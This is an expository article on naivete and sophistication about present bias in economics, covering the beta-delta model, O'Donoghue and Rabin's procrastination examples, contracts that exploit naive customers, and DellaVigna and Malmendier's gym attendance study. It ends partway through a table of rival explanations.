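# Naivete and Sophistication About One's Own Present Bias

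## Present bias and awareness of it

Present bias is the tendency to give extra weight to immediate costs and rewards, which leads people to revise their plans when the time comes to act. For example, someone decides on Wednesday to write a report on Sunday. On Sunday the report is the same length and the day is as free as they expected, but they put it off anyway. Economists have had a formal theory of such reversals since the 1950s, and they apply it to saving, borrowing, exercise, smoking and most kinds of unpleasant work.

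People with present bias may or may not foresee it. Economists call people who fully foresee their own present bias sophisticated, and people who expect to have none naive. Awareness has been hard to measure, and estimates range from almost none to almost complete, depending on the setting and the method.

A self-control problem is the gap between what a person on Wednesday wants their Sunday self to do and what that self does, while naivete is the gap between what they expect it to do and what it does. Someone can have a serious self-control problem and no naivete if they want to write the report on Sunday, are fairly sure they won't, and are right. That person has a reason to promise a colleague a draft by Sunday night, but a naive person makes no such promise because they see nothing to guard against.

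A report left unwritten on Sunday night gives a researcher evidence about the person's present bias, but doesn't show whether the person is naive or sophisticated about it. O'Donoghue and Rabin point out in *Doing It Now or Later* (1999) that a single choice between acting now and acting at one fixed later date depends on the weight a person puts on the present, not on their awareness of the bias. To detect naivete, the researcher needs the person's forecast of their own behavior, or an earlier choice that depended on such a forecast, such as a purchase for later use.

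### The β-δ model

The usual model has two parameters, β (beta) and δ (delta). Write uₜ for the utility a person experiences in period t, meaning the pleasure or displeasure of that period. As Ericson and Laibson (2018), in *Intertemporal Choice*, set it out, the person in period t values everything from then on as

Uₜ = uₜ + β(δuₜ₊₁ + δ²uₜ₊₂ + δ³uₜ₊₃ + …)

The ordinary discount factor δ applies once for each period of delay, while β applies once to everything later than now. Both lie between 0 and 1. If β is 1, the formula reduces to exponential discounting, the standard assumption in economics, and there is no present bias. A lower β means stronger present bias. Ericson and Laibson report that typical estimates put β well below 1 and δ close to 1.

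O'Donoghue and Rabin illustrate present bias with a choice between doing seven hours of an unpleasant job on April 1 and eight hours on April 15. They suggest that virtually everyone asked on February 1 would prefer the seven hours, but that most people asked again on April 1 would put the work off. This is an appeal to the reader's experience, not an experiment. The formula produces the switch if, for example, each hour of work causes one unit of displeasure, δ is 1, and β is 0.8.

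| Date of the choice | Weight of seven hours on April 1 | Weight of eight hours on April 15 | Preferred date |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1 | 0.8 × 7 = 5.6 | 0.8 × 8 = 6.4 | April 1 |
| April 1 | 7 | 0.8 × 8 = 6.4 | April 15 |

In February both dates lie in the future, so β shrinks both costs by the same factor and doesn't affect the comparison. On April 1 it shrinks only the later cost. Economists call it time inconsistency when a person prefers one option for a future date but prefers another when that date arrives.

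Present bias does not always overturn a plan. With a β of 0.9, the eight hours count as 7.2 on April 1, still more than seven, so the person does the work. The person puts it off only if β is below 7/8. Ericson and Laibson generalize this to activities such as exercise, which have an immediate cost c and a later benefit b. With δ again at 1, the person skips the activity today but wants to commit to it for tomorrow whenever b > c > βb. Lapses (departures from one's own earlier plan that present bias causes) should therefore cluster among activities whose benefits only modestly exceed their costs.

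The utilities in the formula come from experiences, not payments. Someone with savings can take a payment in May and still enjoy themselves in April, so their choice of payment date need not reveal anything about β. In *Present Bias*, a review of two decades of research, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2015) call this perhaps the most basic lesson of the standard theory of saving. For this reason, experimenters have moved from asking people when they want money to asking them when they want to do tedious work.

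### Degrees of awareness

*Choice and Procrastination* (O'Donoghue and Rabin 2000; journal version 2001) added a third number to the model, β̂ (beta-hat), which is the β that a person expects to have in all future periods. A sophisticated person has β̂ = β. A naive person has β̂ = 1 even though their β is lower. A partially naive person has β < β̂ < 1. They know they will be tempted but underestimate how much.

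The share of present bias that a person anticipates, (1 − β̂)/(1 − β), summarizes their awareness of it. The share is 0 for a naive person and 1 for a sophisticated one. For example, suppose four people with a β of 0.8 each forecast in February what they will do about the job on April 1.

| β̂ | Share anticipated | Expected weight, on April 1, of eight hours on April 15 | Forecast for April 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
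| 1 | 0 | 8 | Will do the seven hours |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 7.2 | Will do the seven hours |
| 0.85 | 0.75 | 6.8 | Will put it off |
| 0.8 | 1 | 6.4 | Will put it off |

All four put it off. The person who anticipates half of their bias makes the same wrong forecast about April 1 as the person who anticipates none, and the person who anticipates three quarters makes the same correct forecast as the sophisticate. A yes-or-no forecast about one occasion is therefore a coarse measure of self-awareness, and even if most people in a sample forecast wrongly, they may still know a good deal about their own bias.

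The share should also be interpreted alongside β. An error of 0.05 in β̂ is half the bias of someone whose β is 0.9, but only a tenth of the bias of someone whose β is 0.5. When β is exactly 1, there is no present bias to anticipate, so the ratio is undefined.

O'Donoghue and Rabin made two simplifying assumptions about β̂. The first is that the person is certain of it, though a real person might be unsure. The second is that the person believes their later selves will hold the same β̂, which O'Donoghue and Rabin call "complete naivete about her naivete". They doubted that allowing for uncertain beliefs would change their results much, as long as the average belief was still too optimistic.

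### Other reasons why plans and conduct differ

Ordinary impatience can produce the same behaviour on April 1 without a lapse. Suppose β is 1 but the person discounts each fortnight of delay by a factor δ of 0.8. On April 1 the eight hours of work on April 15 weigh 6.4, so they put the job off as before. But in February they would already have wanted and expected to work on April 15, because the two weeks between the dates reduce the weight of the later work by the same proportion whenever they compare the two.

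This person is not very believable, though. A factor of 0.8 a fortnight compounds to about 0.003 over a year, so they would hardly care what happened to them a year from now. O'Donoghue and Rabin make the same argument in their 2015 review with a much milder case. An exponential discounter who cares just 1 percent more about today than about tomorrow gives a year from now a weight of 0.026, and nobody cares about forty times more about today than about the same day next year. In their view, any noticeable discounting over a few days is evidence of present bias.

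Projection bias is harder to tell from naivete, since it too leads people to make plans that they later abandon. It is the tendency to expect one's future tastes to resemble one's present state too closely. Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin, in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility* (2003), write u(c, s) for the utility of consuming c in state s, where the state might be hunger or addiction. A person now in state s′ predicts

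(1 − α)u(c, s) + αu(c, s′)

so that at α = 0 they predict correctly and at α = 1 they expect no change in their tastes. The clearest evidence they review is an experiment by Read and van Leeuwen, who asked office workers to choose a snack for delivery a week later. Among workers who would get it just after lunch, 26 percent of those who chose on a full stomach picked something unhealthy, against 42 percent of those who chose while hungry. Among workers who would get it late in the afternoon, when they could expect to be hungry, the figures were 56 percent for the full and 78 percent for the hungry. People allowed for the hunger they would feel next week, but not enough.

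The mistake there concerns what the snack will be worth, not how heavily the person will weigh the present. Hungry people overestimate their later appetite, and full people underestimate it. Naivete about present bias always leads people to expect too much of themselves, and it persists even when they make the forecast in the same mood in which they will later act. In practice the two get mixed up. Someone who plans Sunday's work while fresh and abandons it while tired may be showing either, and O'Donoghue and Rabin complain in the 2015 review that economists are sometimes too quick to settle on present bias.

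Plans can also fail because circumstances change. Someone who planned to exercise but stays home with a twisted ankle is not showing present bias. Ericson and Laibson account for this by comparing preferences state by state, asking what the person would like to do on Sunday with a sound ankle and what they would like to do with an injured one. Their preferences are inconsistent only if their answer for a given state changes once they are in it. This solves the problem in theory, but the test is harder to apply when a researcher has attendance records and no medical records.

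People can also mispredict their own behavior because they forget. In an experiment in Le Yaouanq's *Anticipating preference reversals* (2015), participants could win a prize on each of ten days by remembering to log in to a website. Beforehand, they stated what fixed chance of winning, whether or not they logged in, they would consider as good as relying on themselves to log in. Comparing that chance with how often they logged in measures overconfidence without depending on the β-δ formula. By this measure, 56 percent were too optimistic, 29 percent were about right and 15 percent were too pessimistic. This pattern looks just like naivete about present bias, although it concerns memory. Ericson and Laibson consider it an open question how much of people's underestimation of their own procrastination comes from naivete, and how much from poor memory or overconfidence about the effort a task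 will take.

### The long-run criterion

The person preferred April 1 in February and April 15 in April, so whether putting the job off was a mistake depends on which preference counts. O'Donoghue and Rabin judge welfare from a "long-run perspective." They imagine a period before the first one, in which the person has nothing to decide and weighs all later periods equally. This amounts to setting β to 1 in the formula, which removes the extra weight on the present. By this criterion, seven hours of work in April are better than eight. The criterion is disputed, and O'Donoghue and Rabin acknowledge that economists have not agreed on one.

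### Origins of the model

The economist Robert Strotz posed the problem in its modern form in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1956). He asked whether a person free to reconsider a plan would stick to it even if all their expectations about future desires and means came true, and concluded that they generally would not. Strotz separated two reasons for caring about a future date. Champagne on September 26 may matter to him because that is his birthday, or because the date is a certain time away. The birthday is fixed, but the time until it shrinks every day. If the weight he puts on the champagne depends on that time in any way other than discounting at a constant rate, the best plan keeps changing.

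Strotz also saw that awareness mattered. People who do not recognise the inconsistency become what he called spendthrifts, while those who do can bind themselves in advance or choose only plans they will actually follow. Strotz himself took his salary in twelve instalments instead of nine, although this meant giving up interest. His formal analysis covered the people who recognise the inconsistency, and he described spendthrifts only in words.

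Phelps and Pollak (1968), in *On second-best national saving and game-equilibrium growth*, introduced the β-δ formula to study how much a nation saves when each generation cares about its descendants, but less than it cares about itself. Laibson (1997), in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting*, replaced the generations with the successive selves of one consumer. He called the formula quasi-hyperbolic because it approximates the hyperbolic curves that psychologists had fitted to the choices of animals and later of people. Laibson's consumers foresee their own reversals and put savings into assets that are slow to sell. George Akerlof's 1991 paper on procrastination had assumed that people do not foresee their reversals.

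O'Donoghue and Rabin noticed that economists assumed either naivete or sophistication and "conspicuously" did not argue for their choice. In 1999 they guessed that people have elements of both. People pay for alcohol clinics and Christmas savings clubs, which makes sense only if they distrust their own self-control, yet they also keep predicting that they will have the willpower to stop smoking tomorrow. O'Donoghue and Rabin therefore modeled both types, giving a naive and a sophisticated person the same present bias (β) and the same task, a report to write on one of four Saturdays, and worked out what each would do.

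## What the theory predicts for naive and sophisticated people

### Four Saturdays

In O'Donoghue and Rabin's example, a person has to write a report on one of four Saturdays and miss that day's film at the local cinema. The films get better every week, with values of 3, 5, 8 and 13, so these are the costs of writing on the first, second, third and fourth Saturday. The person bears the cost that day, while the reward comes later, at work, and is the same whichever Saturday they pick, so it doesn't affect the choice. They can't commit to a date in advance, and they have to write the report on the fourth Saturday if they haven't already. With β at 0.5 and δ at 1, a cost on any later Saturday counts for half as much as the same cost today.

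Someone with no present bias writes the report on the first Saturday, when it costs least.

The naive person compares a cost of 3 today with half of 5 next week, which is 2.5, and goes to the film. They expect to write next week because they believe they will have no present bias then and will prefer a cost of 5 to one of 8 or 13. But next week they compare 5 with half of 8 and wait again, and the week after they compare 8 with half of 13 and wait once more. They end up writing on the last Saturday and missing the best film, which they never planned.

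The sophisticated person reasons backward. On the third Saturday they would put the report off, since half of 13 is less than 8. Skipping the second Saturday therefore means writing on the fourth, which from the second Saturday feels like a loss of 6.5. Writing on the second Saturday means a loss of only 5, so they would write then. Knowing this, they see the mediocre film on the first Saturday and write the report a week later, since waiting feels like a loss of 2.5 and writing immediately a loss of 3.

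The report costs the three people 3, 5 and 13 by the long-run criterion. The naive and sophisticated people have the same present bias, so the difference between 5 and 13 comes entirely from their beliefs.

O'Donoghue and Rabin prove that when a one-time task has immediate costs, a sophisticated person never does worse than a naive one. They also show that if no cost or reward exceeds X, a sophisticated person loses at most (1 − β)/β times X compared with someone without present bias, so a slight bias does only slight harm. A naive person can lose almost 2X however slight the bias is, because they can keep repeating the same small mistake.

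Awareness can also make a person act too early. In another of O'Donoghue and Rabin's examples, someone has to write a paper on Friday night, Saturday or Sunday. The paper is worth 12 if written on Friday and 18 on either of the other days, and the sports they would miss on the three days are worth 3, 8 and 13. Saturday is the best day to write it. But with β at 0.5, the sophisticated person knows that on Saturday they would put it off until Sunday, so they write a worse paper on Friday.

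### Partial naivete in the same example

Sarver's (2024) lecture slides, *Naive Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting*, extend the four-Saturdays example to people who anticipate only some of their bias. Such a person predicts their future choices by reasoning backward as the sophisticated person does, but with β̂ in place of β. When each Saturday comes, they choose with their actual β of 0.5.

| β̂ | Forecast for the third Saturday | Forecast for the second Saturday | Writes the report on |
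|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 8 against 0.6 × 13 = 7.8: will wait | 5 against 0.6 × 13 = 7.8: will write | the second |
| 0.62 | 8 against 0.62 × 13 = 8.06: will write | 5 against 0.62 × 8 = 4.96: will wait | the first |
| 0.7 | 8 against 0.7 × 13 = 9.1: will write | 5 against 0.7 × 8 = 5.6: will write | the fourth |

The person with a β̂ of 0.6 makes the same forecasts as the sophisticated person and so behaves the same way. The person with a β̂ of 0.7 always expects to write the following week and delays to the end, like the fully naive person. The person in the middle row thinks that skipping the first Saturday means writing on the third. That feels like a loss of 4, compared with 3 for writing today, so they write at once. They get the best outcome of anyone with present bias because their forecast is mistaken, since they would in fact have waited on the third Saturday.

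People with a β̂ below 8/13 (about 0.615) write on the second Saturday, those with a β̂ from 8/13 up to 5/8 (0.625) write on the first, and those with a β̂ of 5/8 or above write on the last. Someone who foresees three quarters of their present bias behaves exactly like someone who foresees none of it, while someone who foresees four fifths behaves like a full sophisticate.

These jumps partly reflect the fixed, known costs. Sarver finds it a bit strange that the sophisticated person alternates between acting and waiting. If costs rise by half each period, for instance, that person acts in the first period when the total number of periods is odd and in the second when it is even. Sarver notes that Carroll and colleagues (2009) introduced uncertainty into an endless version of the problem and found more intuitive behavior, in which the person acts whenever the cost falls below a constant threshold.

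Uncertainty helps because it makes the perceived cost of waiting change gradually with β̂. Suppose the third Saturday's cost in the example is equally likely to be anything from 6 to 10, and the person learns it only on the day. On the second Saturday, waiting then feels like an expected cost of about 6.1 to someone with a β̂ of 0.5, 5.1 at 0.6, 4.4 at 0.7 and 4 at 1. With a fixed cost of 8, it feels like either 6.5 or 4. If the second Saturday's cost is random too, the chance of writing that day also changes gradually with β̂.

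Even with smoothing, small errors can do harm. Sarver shows that in any one problem, a person whose β̂ is close enough to β behaves like a sophisticate, but that for any gap between the two, there is some problem in which the person does far worse. Suppose β is 0.8, β̂ is 0.85 and a chore takes 20 percent more effort each week it is put off. Each week, doing it next week feels like 0.8 × 1.2 = 0.96 times the effort of doing it now, so the person waits. They expect to act next week, because they think waiting another week will then feel like 0.85 × 1.2 = 1.02 times the effort. After ten weeks, the chore takes about six times as much effort as it did at the start.

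### When the reward comes first

O'Donoghue and Rabin then reverse the example by giving the person a coupon for one film and no money for others. The values 3, 5, 8 and 13 are now rewards the person enjoys on the day they see the film. Someone without present bias waits for the last film.

The naive person expects to do the same. On the first two Saturdays, they compare 3 and then 5 with 6.5, which is half of 13, and wait. On the third, they compare 8 with 6.5 and use the coupon.

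The sophisticated person knows that they would give in on the third Saturday. On the second, waiting is therefore worth only half of 8, so they would take the 5. On the first, waiting is worth half of 5, so they take the 3. They see the worst film of the four because they correctly predict every later lapse. O'Donoghue and Rabin compare this to how cooperation unravels in a prisoner's dilemma that both players know will end. The harm is also reversed, since a slight bias can severely hurt only the sophisticated person when rewards are immediate.

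Awareness helps when foreseeing later lapses makes a lapse today look more harmful, and hurts when it makes one look less harmful. Someone who has been putting off quitting smoking is better off knowing that they won't quit tomorrow either, but someone who is sure they will end up addicted may decide they might as well start now. O'Donoghue and Rabin think awareness helps in most real situations. They also suspect, but did not prove, that a little uncertainty could weaken the unraveling.

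The result also depends on the person having only one coupon. In another example, the films are worth 6, 11 and 21, β is again 0.5, and the person has coupons for two of them. The naive person sees the first film, planning to save the other coupon for the third, but then uses it on the second, for a total of 17. The sophisticated person realizes that after seeing the first film they would use the other coupon on the second, so they skip the first and see the last two, for a total of 32.

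### More options and higher stakes

In *Choice and Procrastination*, O'Donoghue and Rabin let the person choose which task to do as well as when to do it. There is no deadline, and the person can do only one task, once. A task costs c in the period when they do it and brings a benefit v in every period after that. Doing it now is worth

−c + βδv/(1 − δ)

while a naive person who plans to do it next period values that plan at

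βδ(−c + δv/(1 − δ)).

In one example, a fully naive person with a β of 0.6 has two tasks. One is free and brings 11 per period, and the other costs 40 and brings 20 per period.

| δ | Benefits per period | Free task now | Costly task now | Best plan for next period | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 11 and 20 | 26.4 | 8 | 21.1 | Does the free task at once |
| 0.9 | 11 and 20 | 59.4 | 68 | 75.6 | Never does either |
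| 0.8 | 22 and 40 | 52.8 | 56 | 57.6 | Never does either |
| 0.8 | 44 and 80 | 105.6 | 152 | 134.4 | Does the costly task at once |

In the second row the person cares more about the future, and in the third the benefits have doubled. Either change makes acting more valuable, yet stops the person from acting. This happens because they choose a task by its total long-run benefit but decide when to do it by comparing its cost with what they would lose by waiting one period. Higher stakes make them switch to the bigger task, which is easier to put off. If the benefits double again, they would lose too much by waiting even one period, so they act. More importance therefore doesn't always mean more delay.

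The second row also shows how an extra option can do harm. If only the free task were available, the person would do it immediately, because they value doing it now at 59.4 and doing it next period at 53.5. When the better task is also available, they do nothing. O'Donoghue and Rabin prove that an extra option never has this effect on a fully sophisticated person, but that for anyone even slightly naive, some extra task would have it.

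Retirement savings illustrate how higher stakes can lead to more procrastination. Someone has $10,000 in an account paying 1 percent and could easily move it to one paying 6 percent. Because retirement matters so much to them, they decide to search for an account paying 6.2 percent, then put off the search for years. With only $1,000 at stake, they might have chosen the 6 percent account immediately.

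O'Donoghue and Rabin call endless delay an artifact of a simple model, since in practice deadlines or experience would eventually end it.

### How firms profit from naivete

People who misjudge their future behavior will also misjudge what a contract will cost them. DellaVigna and Malmendier (2004) showed in *Contract Design and Self-Control* how firms design contracts around such mistakes, and they later documented the mistakes among gym members. Heidhues and Kőszegi (2010) applied the idea to lending in *Exploiting Naivete about Self-Control in the Credit Market*.

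Suppose a borrower can repay a loan with $100 next month, or with $40 next month and $80 the month after. Each dollar repaid causes one unit of displeasure, δ is 1, and β is 0.7. When the borrower signs, both months are in the future, so they prefer repaying $100 to repaying $120. When the first payment is due, paying $100 feels worse than 40 + 0.7 × 80 = 96, so the borrower chooses the slower option and, if naive, pays $20 more than they expected. A sophisticated borrower expects to repay $120 and so prefers a loan with a fixed repayment of, say, $110.

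Partial awareness doesn't protect the borrower, because anyone with a β̂ above 0.75 expects to repay on time, including someone who anticipates 80 percent of their bias.

*Competitive Credit and Present Bias* (Chatterjee and Garrett, 2026) summarizes the Heidhues and Kőszegi model, in which lenders offer good terms for early repayment, and borrowers with present bias repay late and pay a penalty. By the long-run criterion, they borrow too much and repay too late. Competition between lenders doesn't fix this. A lender that dropped the penalty would have to raise its other charges to break even, and naive borrowers, who don't expect to pay the penalty, would go to a rival.

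Chatterjee and Garrett ask how much of this depends on present bias. In their model, a borrower draws a new discount factor every period, sometimes patient and sometimes impatient, and may overestimate the chance of being patient. The borrower makes a plan for each case and sticks to it, so there is no time inconsistency. A borrower who is certain of being patient but never is matches the fully naive borrower of earlier models. Even when the borrower's beliefs are correct, the contracts still penalize early spending. A contract can give borrowers more when they turn out to be patient, but it has to pay the extra late to keep impatient borrowers from claiming the same deal.

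A late-payment penalty is therefore weak evidence that borrowers are naive. Heidhues and Kőszegi had argued that a conventional model would predict nearly the opposite contracts. Chatterjee and Garrett also reach a different conclusion about welfare. They judge borrowers' welfare by the impatience borrowers actually have, and often find that borrowers spend too late rather than too early. When borrowers' beliefs are correct, a regulator who knows no more than the lenders can't make borrowers better off. Whether a loan harms someone therefore depends a good deal on whether one treats their impatience as a mistake.

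Most of this literature treats the number of naive customers as fixed. Balzer and Young (2026), in *The Depth and Reach of Exploitation*, let it respond to the contract. In their model, customers are naive by default but can put time and mental effort into working out how they will really behave. They do so if the loss they would avoid outweighs the effort. A firm with no competitors then has to weigh how much it takes from each naive customer against how many customers stay naive.

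Suppose a firm could take up to $80 from each naive customer, and the mental cost of working out the contract ranges evenly from $0 to $100 across customers. If the firm took the full $80, four fifths of customers would work out the contract, and it would make an average of $16 per customer. If it took $50, half would stay naive and it would average $25. The firm therefore takes less than it could, which protects even the customers who never think about the contract.

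Policies that help when awareness is fixed can backfire when people decide whether to make the mental effort to become aware. A campaign that makes contracts easier to understand may mainly reach people who were already close to understanding them. Those who remain naive are the least likely to react to worse terms, so the firm can exploit them more. If people expect help to arrive after they decide whether to make the effort, they have less reason to make it. Competition can also worsen exploitation, because competing firms ignore how their terms affect the number of people who stay naive. The share of sophisticated customers is a poor measure of a policy's success, because a policy that makes contracts much fairer gives people less reason to study them.

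Balzer and Young acknowledge that the model awkwardly requires customers to weigh the cost of a mistake they don't yet know they are making. They suggest that people may know in general that they misjudge themselves, or that the model stands in for a slower process of learning from experience and advice. If the model is roughly right, people should be more aware of their bias where naivete is expensive, which could explain some of the variation in measured awareness.

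### What choices alone can reveal

Researchers can sometimes detect present bias from people's actions alone, without any forecasts. O'Donoghue and Rabin give an example in which a person must do a task on one of three dates. The task brings a reward of 1 at no cost on the first date, a reward of 8 at a cost of 5 on the second, and no reward at a cost of 1 on the third. A naive person with a β of 0.5 waits for the second date, puts the task off again because the cost is immediate, and incurs a cost of 1 for no reward on the third. Nobody with time-consistent preferences would turn down a free reward and then accept a cost for no reward. A sophisticated person can make a similarly bad choice at the start to keep themselves from doing something worse later.

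*Revealing Sophistication and Naïveté from Procrastination* (Freeman, 2016) distinguishes the two types by comparing what the same person does with different sets of options. An example is a person with one coupon and a β of 0.5 who can choose among the films worth 5, 8 and 13 on three successive Saturdays.

Given only the 5 and the 8, a naive person takes the 5 at once, because they value the delayed 8 at only 4. If the 13 is added, they wait for it but then give in and take the 8. Adding the 13 makes them act later, even though they never take it. Given only the 5 and the 13, a sophisticated person waits for the 13. If the 8 is added, they take the 5 at once, because they know they would otherwise give in to the 8. Here the unused option makes them act earlier. Freeman proves, without relying on the β-δ formula, that naive people show only the first kind of reversal and sophisticated people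 only the second. This result is hard to use in practice because the researcher needs to see the same person, or very similar people, facing two sets of options that differ in the right way.

Most records show only when people finished one task, such as filing a tax return. In *Identifying Present Bias from the Timing of Choices*, Heidhues and Strack (2021) prove that such records aren't enough to identify present bias. In their model, the net benefit of doing the task varies randomly from period to period, and the researcher doesn't know its distribution. The model implies that, among people who haven't yet finished, the chance of finishing rises toward the deadline. But given a suitable distribution of benefits, any record with that pattern fits any values of β and δ, whether the person is sophisticated or fully naive.

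Completion dates alone can't show whether people have present bias. Suppose a task is due in two weeks, and 40 percent of people finish in the first week and the rest have to finish in the second. Someone without present bias acts in the first week if the cost is below average, while someone with a β of 0.5 acts only if it is below half the average. The same 40 percent would finish early if nobody had present bias and costs were below average 40 percent of the time, or if everyone had a β of 0.5 and costs were below half the average 40 percent of the time. A rush before a deadline is therefore not evidence of procrastination.

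Richer data help somewhat. Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2020), in *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, study records that include a variable that affects a person's future prospects but not their present costs and benefits. In principle, such records usually narrow β and δ down to a few possible pairs of values, but in practice they pin down the product βδ well and the separate values poorly, because a low β and a low δ have nearly the same effect on these choices. The method also assumes that people are fully sophisticated, and Abbring and colleagues say it doesn't readily extend to naivete. They suggest looking instead at preference reversals, or at people's willingness to restrict their own later choices.

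Strack and Taubinsky (2026), in *Dynamic Preference "Reversals" and Time Inconsistency*, show that a reversal is weak evidence of present bias when people may learn something between making a plan and carrying it out. Suppose someone plans on Wednesday whether to write a report on Sunday. On nine Sundays out of ten, putting it off turns out better by 1 unit, and on the tenth it turns out worse by 10. On Wednesday the person doesn't know which kind of Sunday is coming, so they plan to write, because the expected loss from delay (1 unit) is larger than the expected gain (0.9 units). On Sunday they find out, and nine times in ten they put the report off. Their changes of plan are all toward delay, even though they have no present bias.

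For preferences with a single peak, where options get worse the further they lie from the best one, Strack and Taubinsky find that revised plans rule out time consistency only if people always reverse their earlier ranking of some pair of options. Real data rarely show this pattern. Researchers can get around the problem by measuring in money how strongly people prefer one option to another. In the example, writing on Sunday is worth 0.1 to the person on Wednesday, and its value on Sundays also averages 0.1. For someone with present bias, the Sunday average would be lower than the Wednesday value. That would establish the bias, but the researcher would still have to ask on Wednesday what the person expected to do.

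## Gym contracts and attendance records

A person's choice of gym contract can serve as a forecast of their attendance. Someone who pays a flat monthly fee at a gym that also sells single visits presumably expects to go often, and attendance records show whether they did. Heidhues and Strack proved that naivete can't be identified from task completion dates alone, and they point to gym contracts as data that can reveal it.

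*Paying Not to Go to the Gym* (DellaVigna and Malmendier, 2006) is the best-known study of such data. It uses billing and attendance records for 7,752 people who joined one of three New England health clubs from April 1997 onward. The records cover a little over three years, and staff swiped a member's card at every visit.

Two of the clubs charged $70 to $85 a month for a contract that renewed automatically until the member canceled, in person or in writing. An annual contract cost ten times the monthly fee and expired after twelve months unless the member signed up again. People could also pay $12 for a single visit or $100 for a ten-visit pass. The third club offered the same options at lower prices. Among members who chose a flat-fee contract, 89 percent started with the monthly one.

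### The price of a visit

Someone who forecasts correctly and has no present bias should choose the monthly fee only if it is cheaper per visit than the pass. DellaVigna and Malmendier tested this using the first six months of membership for 866 monthly members who paid at least $70 a month themselves. These members paid an average of $75.26 a month, including partial first months and some free promotional ones, and went 4.36 times a month. They paid about $17.27 per visit, compared with $10 with a pass, and would have had to go seven or eight times a month to break even.

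80 percent of these members would have paid less for the same number of visits if they had used passes. That figure is weaker evidence than the average price per visit, because a sensible person can join hoping to form a habit and then fail to. But if members' forecasts had been right on average, the frequent visitors would have brought the average price down to $10 or less.

Monthly members who joined before October 1997 spent an average of $1,423 over their whole membership, $614 more than passes would have cost. Annual members who joined in the same period lost nothing on average, which DellaVigna and Malmendier attribute to the contract's automatic expiry. The $614 figure assumes that people would have gone just as often with passes. In *Overestimating Self-Control* (2004), an earlier draft, DellaVigna and Malmendier acknowledged that this may overstate the loss for people with present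 bias, because they would have gone less often if they had to pay for each visit.

Faulty records are an unlikely explanation. Staff would have had to miss more than 40 percent of visits for a true price of $10 per visit to appear as $17. The clubs also reported attendance to employers who subsidized memberships, so they had reason to count accurately.

### Slow cancellations

On average, 2.31 full months passed between a monthly member's last visit and the end of the contract, at a cost of $187. For a fifth of members, the gap was at least four months. This count is conservative because it includes only full months. Someone who last came on March 10 and canceled on April 5, with the membership ending on April 30, counts as having waited one month.

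DellaVigna and Malmendier calculated how long a person without present bias would wait to cancel. Someone who pays $70 a month and has stopped going loses $2.33 a day. Suppose the hassle of canceling varies from day to day, and on one day in five it is no worse than losing $10. A person who cancels on the first such day waits four days on average. A person who holds out for an even easier day can save at most $10, so they shouldn't expect to pay more than that in fees while waiting, which again limits the wait to about four days. A sophisticated person with a β of 0.8 would wait about five days at most.

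A naive person keeps expecting to cancel tomorrow. If the hassle of canceling is always equivalent to losing $15 and each day's delay costs $1, someone with a β of 0.7 sees canceling tomorrow as a loss of 0.7 × $16 = $11.20. That is less than the $15 loss from canceling today, so they wait, and they make the same comparison the next day. When the hassle varies a little around $15, DellaVigna and Malmendier found that a naive person with this β delays for over 60 days on average, and for more than four months about a fifth of the time. Both figures match the records. A sophisticated person in the same model waits less than 15 days, even with a β of 0.5.

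The match depends partly on the assumption that the hassle of canceling varies little from day to day. If it varies much more, the naive person soon has a day when canceling is easy, and cancels, so the model no longer fits. Heidhues and Strack's proof doesn't cover canceling, which saves money every month from then on, but the conclusion here also depends on hassle that nobody observed.

The second is that members didn't know the cancellation deadline. Anyone who canceled after the 10th of the month owed the next month's fee. By the calculations in the 2004 draft, a naive person who knew this would put off canceling only if canceling saved them less than about $7 a month, since missing the deadline costs a whole month's savings. Someone who thinks waiting costs only one more day's fee might delay indefinitely even if canceling would save them $190 a month. Many members do seem not to know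 the deadline. DellaVigna and Malmendier surveyed 20 people whose clubs had a monthly deadline, and only one knew the date.

Monthly members were also 17 percent more likely than annual members to be enrolled after the first year. The difference was 6.6 percentage points on a base of about 40 percent, after adjusting for age, sex and other characteristics. This is surprising because monthly members pay extra for the freedom to leave, and annual members are keener, making 10 percent more visits in their second to fourth months. But the annual contract ends automatically, while monthly members have to cancel, which they can put off. By the 27th month the difference was no longer statistically significant.

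Attendance over time gives more mixed support. If people who rarely came had left promptly, average visits among those remaining should have risen. Among monthly members paying at least $70, average visits fell from 4.36 a month in the first six months to 3.63 in the next six, and stayed below 4 in the following year. Among all monthly members, including those with subsidies, average visits fell at first but recovered to slightly above their starting level.

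### A survey in a shopping mall

The clubs' records don't include members' forecasts of their own attendance, so in August 2002 DellaVigna and Malmendier interviewed 48 people in a mall in Walnut Creek, California, who said they belonged to or attended a health club. On average, they expected to go 9.5 times in September. Members of the New England clubs had gone 4.17 times a month.

The two numbers come from different people, on opposite coasts and several years apart, and nobody checked how often the Californians went. People who tell an interviewer that they attend a gym may be more active than the average gym member. The comparison is supported by how little average attendance in New England varied between groups. It was below 4.75 visits in 23 of 24 groups defined by club, age and sex. Still, a survey like this can't show that any particular person forecast wrongly, because that requires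 a forecast and an attendance record for the same person. Garon, Masse and Michaud (2014), in *Health Club Attendance, Expectations and Self-control*, collected both at 14 clubs in Montreal, where new members expected to make about 3 visits a week and made 1.37.

DellaVigna and Malmendier also asked the people in the mall to imagine that they expected to go five times a month, and to choose between a $70 monthly fee and ten-visit passes. Thirty chose the passes, which suggests that the monthly contract appeals to people in large part because they expect to go often. The other 18 chose to pay $70 for visits that would have cost them $50 with passes, so overestimated attendance probably doesn't fully explain the contract's appeal.

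### Rival explanations

DellaVigna and Malmendier compared their findings with a list of possible explanations. The table covers the main ones.

| Explanation | High price per visit | High forecasts in the survey | Slow canceling | More monthly members staying past a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dislike of paying per visit | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Deliberate self-commitment | Yes | No | No | No |
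| Forgetting to cancel | No | No | Yes | Yes, if people don't foresee it |
| Sales pressure | Yes | No | Yes | Doubtful |
| Naivete about present bias | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Overestimated future efficiency | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Some people may dislike paying for each visit enough to keep a flat-fee contract they barely use. Paying per visit was little trouble in practice, since a pass required only a short form and worked like a membership card at the door. Avoiding that form would have to be worth over $70 to them to explain the overpayment. A psychological dislike is harder to rule out, but it should make people renew annual contracts just as readily as monthly ones.

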